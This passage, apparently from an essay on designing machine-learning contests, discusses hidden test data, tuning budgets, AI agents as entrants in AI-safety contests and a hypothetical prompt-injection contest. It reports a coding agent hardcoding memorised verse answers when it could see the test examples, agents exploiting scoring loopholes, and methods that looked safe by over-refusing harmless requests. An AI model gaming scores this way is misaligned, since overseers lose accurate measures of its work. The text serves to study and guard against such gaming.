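### Held-out tasks of a different kind

Hidden test data is an old safeguard. Escalante and Kruchinina name a 2003 NeurIPS contest as one of the earliest in machine learning to use it. Recent work with agents shows what can happen when test data isn't hidden.

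In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, a blank file and asked them to write a program that identifies Quran verses in error-prone transcripts of recitations. Each agent had three runs. In the first study, the agents could see the examples that determined their score. Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into each program, largely as memorised answers, while Claude Code wrote none. Codex's average error was less than a tenth of Claude Code's.

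For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a hidden test, told the agents about it, stopped showing them the correct answers when they failed, and isolated the runs from one another. The agents stopped memorising, and Codex lost its lead on the visible examples. But on the hidden examples, Codex was better at identifying verses and dividing the transcript between them. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, we can't tell how much the hidden test contributed.

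Hidden examples from the same source as the public ones expose memorised answers, but not methods that rely on an assumption that holds throughout that source. Melting Pot's hidden scenarios were so similar to the public ones that entrants could still tune for them, but in TrojAI's Round 13, new triggers reduced the linear method's performance almost to chance. Organisers need to choose carefully how hidden tests differ from the public tasks, because a test that has little in common with those tasks could mostly reward luck.

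### The tuning budget

Confirm Labs made GCG seven times faster by adjusting its settings, so a baseline's score means little without a record of how much work went into it. Organisers could report how many settings they tried, the computing time and the hours of human work.

*AgentGA* (2026) illustrates how a baseline's budget can affect the measured improvement. The paper tests a system whose agents build on earlier solutions in 16 Kaggle contests. The system beat 71.1% of human entrants on average, compared with 65.8% for a version that always restarted from the initial material. When the restarting version used its full budget instead of stopping early, it reached 67.3%, which reduced the lead from 5.4 points to 3.9.

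Teams that make more attempts also benefit more from luck. In an invented example, if chance typically moves a score by 3 points in either direction and a team submits 150 equally good methods, the highest-scoring one will appear about 8 points better than it is. A baseline that the organisers ran once gets no such advantage. No one has tested whether requiring organisers to report their tuning leads to better baselines, but trying it would take little effort.

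### When the entrants are AI agents

Chen and colleagues' main experiment covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection, where a model obeys commands hidden in the material it reads. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and shared the results.

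The agents had two kinds of baseline to beat, the untrained model and a set of 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the failures. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, as a percentage of that gap. They combined the results for three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

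The agents' best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). Chen and colleagues report that these methods beat the best human idea on all seven failures, for example by 67% to 10% on jailbreaks. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while each agent score was the best of roughly 150. The comparison was more even on cost, since five agents at $4 an hour each cost at most $960 for 48 hours, excluding graphics cards, and one human idea cost up to $1,200.

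Neither baseline was a well-tuned published method. A smaller experiment used a much stronger comparison, Anthropic's own training of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of that model for about 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

#### What carried over

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Some of these tests were more demanding than others. The power-seeking test used new games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on, while the prompt injection test used a different kind of task, in which the model operated tools. The methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

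When agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvements mostly didn't carry over to others. In one run on prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was developed for. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. Chen and colleagues then had three teams of eight agents each work on a different jailbreak benchmark. All three teams improved their scores, but the winners' average change on the other tests was close to zero.

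Refusing more requests was an easy way to look safe. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods that passed this check. A contest without such a check would probably have given the prize to one of the rejected methods.

Their check on general ability was less strict. The models' ability to follow instructions fell with all ten failed methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. These methods still passed this check because the test was too small to distinguish such drops from chance.

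Narrow fixes become a bigger problem when agents can test many methods with little effort. The three jailbreak teams trained and scored 453 methods, more than most human entrants could try in a contest, so they were likely to find any easy way to raise the score without meeting the goal. A stronger baseline on the same benchmark wouldn't have prevented this, since agents would only have needed a higher score on the same test. Using several different benchmarks and checking for side effects did much more to prevent it.

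Small differences at the top of a leaderboard may also mean little. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for prompt injection, rating bad behaviour from 1 to 10. The untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 2.5, and the winner scored 2.1. For deception, the middle method did slightly better than the winner. They caution that four methods per failure are too few to be sure. Still, on this evidence, giving nearly all of the prize to first place looks hard to justify.

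#### How much the supplied code matters to agents

Agents seem to depend less on their starting point the longer they work. *HarnessTTT* (2026) compared an agent system that started a mathematical optimisation problem from a default program with one that started from a stronger program. Over 15 rounds, the gap between them shrank from 0.013 to 0.007 but didn't close. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't.

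A weak starting point doesn't make agents inventive, though. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models working but deliberately poor code for 36 tasks. Of the 252 best solutions, 111 combined several known techniques, 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring and only three contained a new approach. The study had no version with good starting code, so it can't show whether the poor code explains why so few solutions were new. Stronger models have also come out since.

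Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agent designs on 18 tasks in their benchmark *FML-bench*, each with an established baseline to improve. Runs that moved further from the baseline's code tended to improve more, but runs that tried a wider variety of solutions didn't. An organiser may still want variety, because the best-scoring method isn't always the one that serves the research goal, but agents have little reason to provide it if they are only trying to raise a score.

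The way an agent searches may matter more than the number of baselines. In *GEAR*, Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026) found that an agent that kept only its best program soon stopped improving, while versions that developed a population of programs continued to improve. Several baselines might therefore be more useful to agents that develop each one separately, but nobody seems to have tested this.

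### A worked design

In a hypothetical contest on prompt injection, entrants train a supplied model to handle a user's e-mail without obeying commands an attacker has hidden in the messages. The stated goal is to find training methods that work against new kinds of attack. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A test case counts as a success only if the model completes the user's task and ignores the hidden command. The floor is the untrained model, which succeeds in 40% of cases. For the ceiling, the organisers delete the attacker's text from the same messages and run the untrained model again, and it succeeds in 90%. For each type of attack, an entry with a success rate of x% then scores

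s = (x − 40) / (90 − 40)

The final ranking uses an entry's lowest s across three hidden types of attack.

| Entry | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Average s | Lowest s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 85% | 85% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| All-rounder | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Ranking by the average would reward the specialist despite its weakness to attack C, as happened in the 2017 contest.

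The organisers supply three baselines: a warning in the model's instructions, training on examples of attacks, and a filter that removes suspicious text. All three come with working code on the first day and have the same published tuning budget. The prize fund is $50,000. Half goes to the best scores and $15,000 to the methods that judges consider most useful for the stated goal. The organisers hold back the last $10,000 for six months, then award it to the entry that works best on a model that wasn't part of the contest.

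| Choice | Known failure it guards against | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Success requires finishing the user's task | Models that look safe because they refuse harmless requests | Tested on AI agents |
| The floor and a do-nothing score appear on the leaderboard | Recall no better than chance in the 2023 trojan contest | Used |
| A ceiling from cleaned messages | Continued tuning of a nearly solved task, as in static routing | Used |
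| Three baselines with working code | KABasalt's extra groundwork for learning from preferences | Advice |
| A simple warning as one baseline | Early autoencoder results that vanished against simple methods | Advice |
| Equal, published tuning budgets | Comparisons with a badly tuned GCG | Advice |
| Hidden attacks of new types | Hidden scenarios too similar to the public ones in Melting Pot | Partly tested |
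| Ranking by the lowest score | A winner with 11.8% worst-case accuracy in 2017 | Advice |
| One scored entry a day, with finalists rerun | Agents that resubmit a model and hope for luck | Advice |
| A prize for the method | Scripted winners in BASALT | Used |
| A delayed prize for reuse | An unlearning winner that transferred less well than the fourth-placed entry | Advice |

The design allows hand-written filters, since a list of suspicious phrases isn't a narrow fix if it stops three kinds of attack that its author has never seen.

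Ranking entries by their lowest score makes luck more important, because one unlucky result can decide an entry's place. With 1,000 test cases for each type of attack, a success rate of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, or 0.03 on the final scale. The organisers could treat entries whose scores differ by less than that as tied and split the prize.

The hidden attacks are also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the defence first, as Athalye and Carlini did with TSAIL's. The organisers could give a second group of entrants full access to the finalists' models and invite them to attack, but this would make the contest longer and more expensive.
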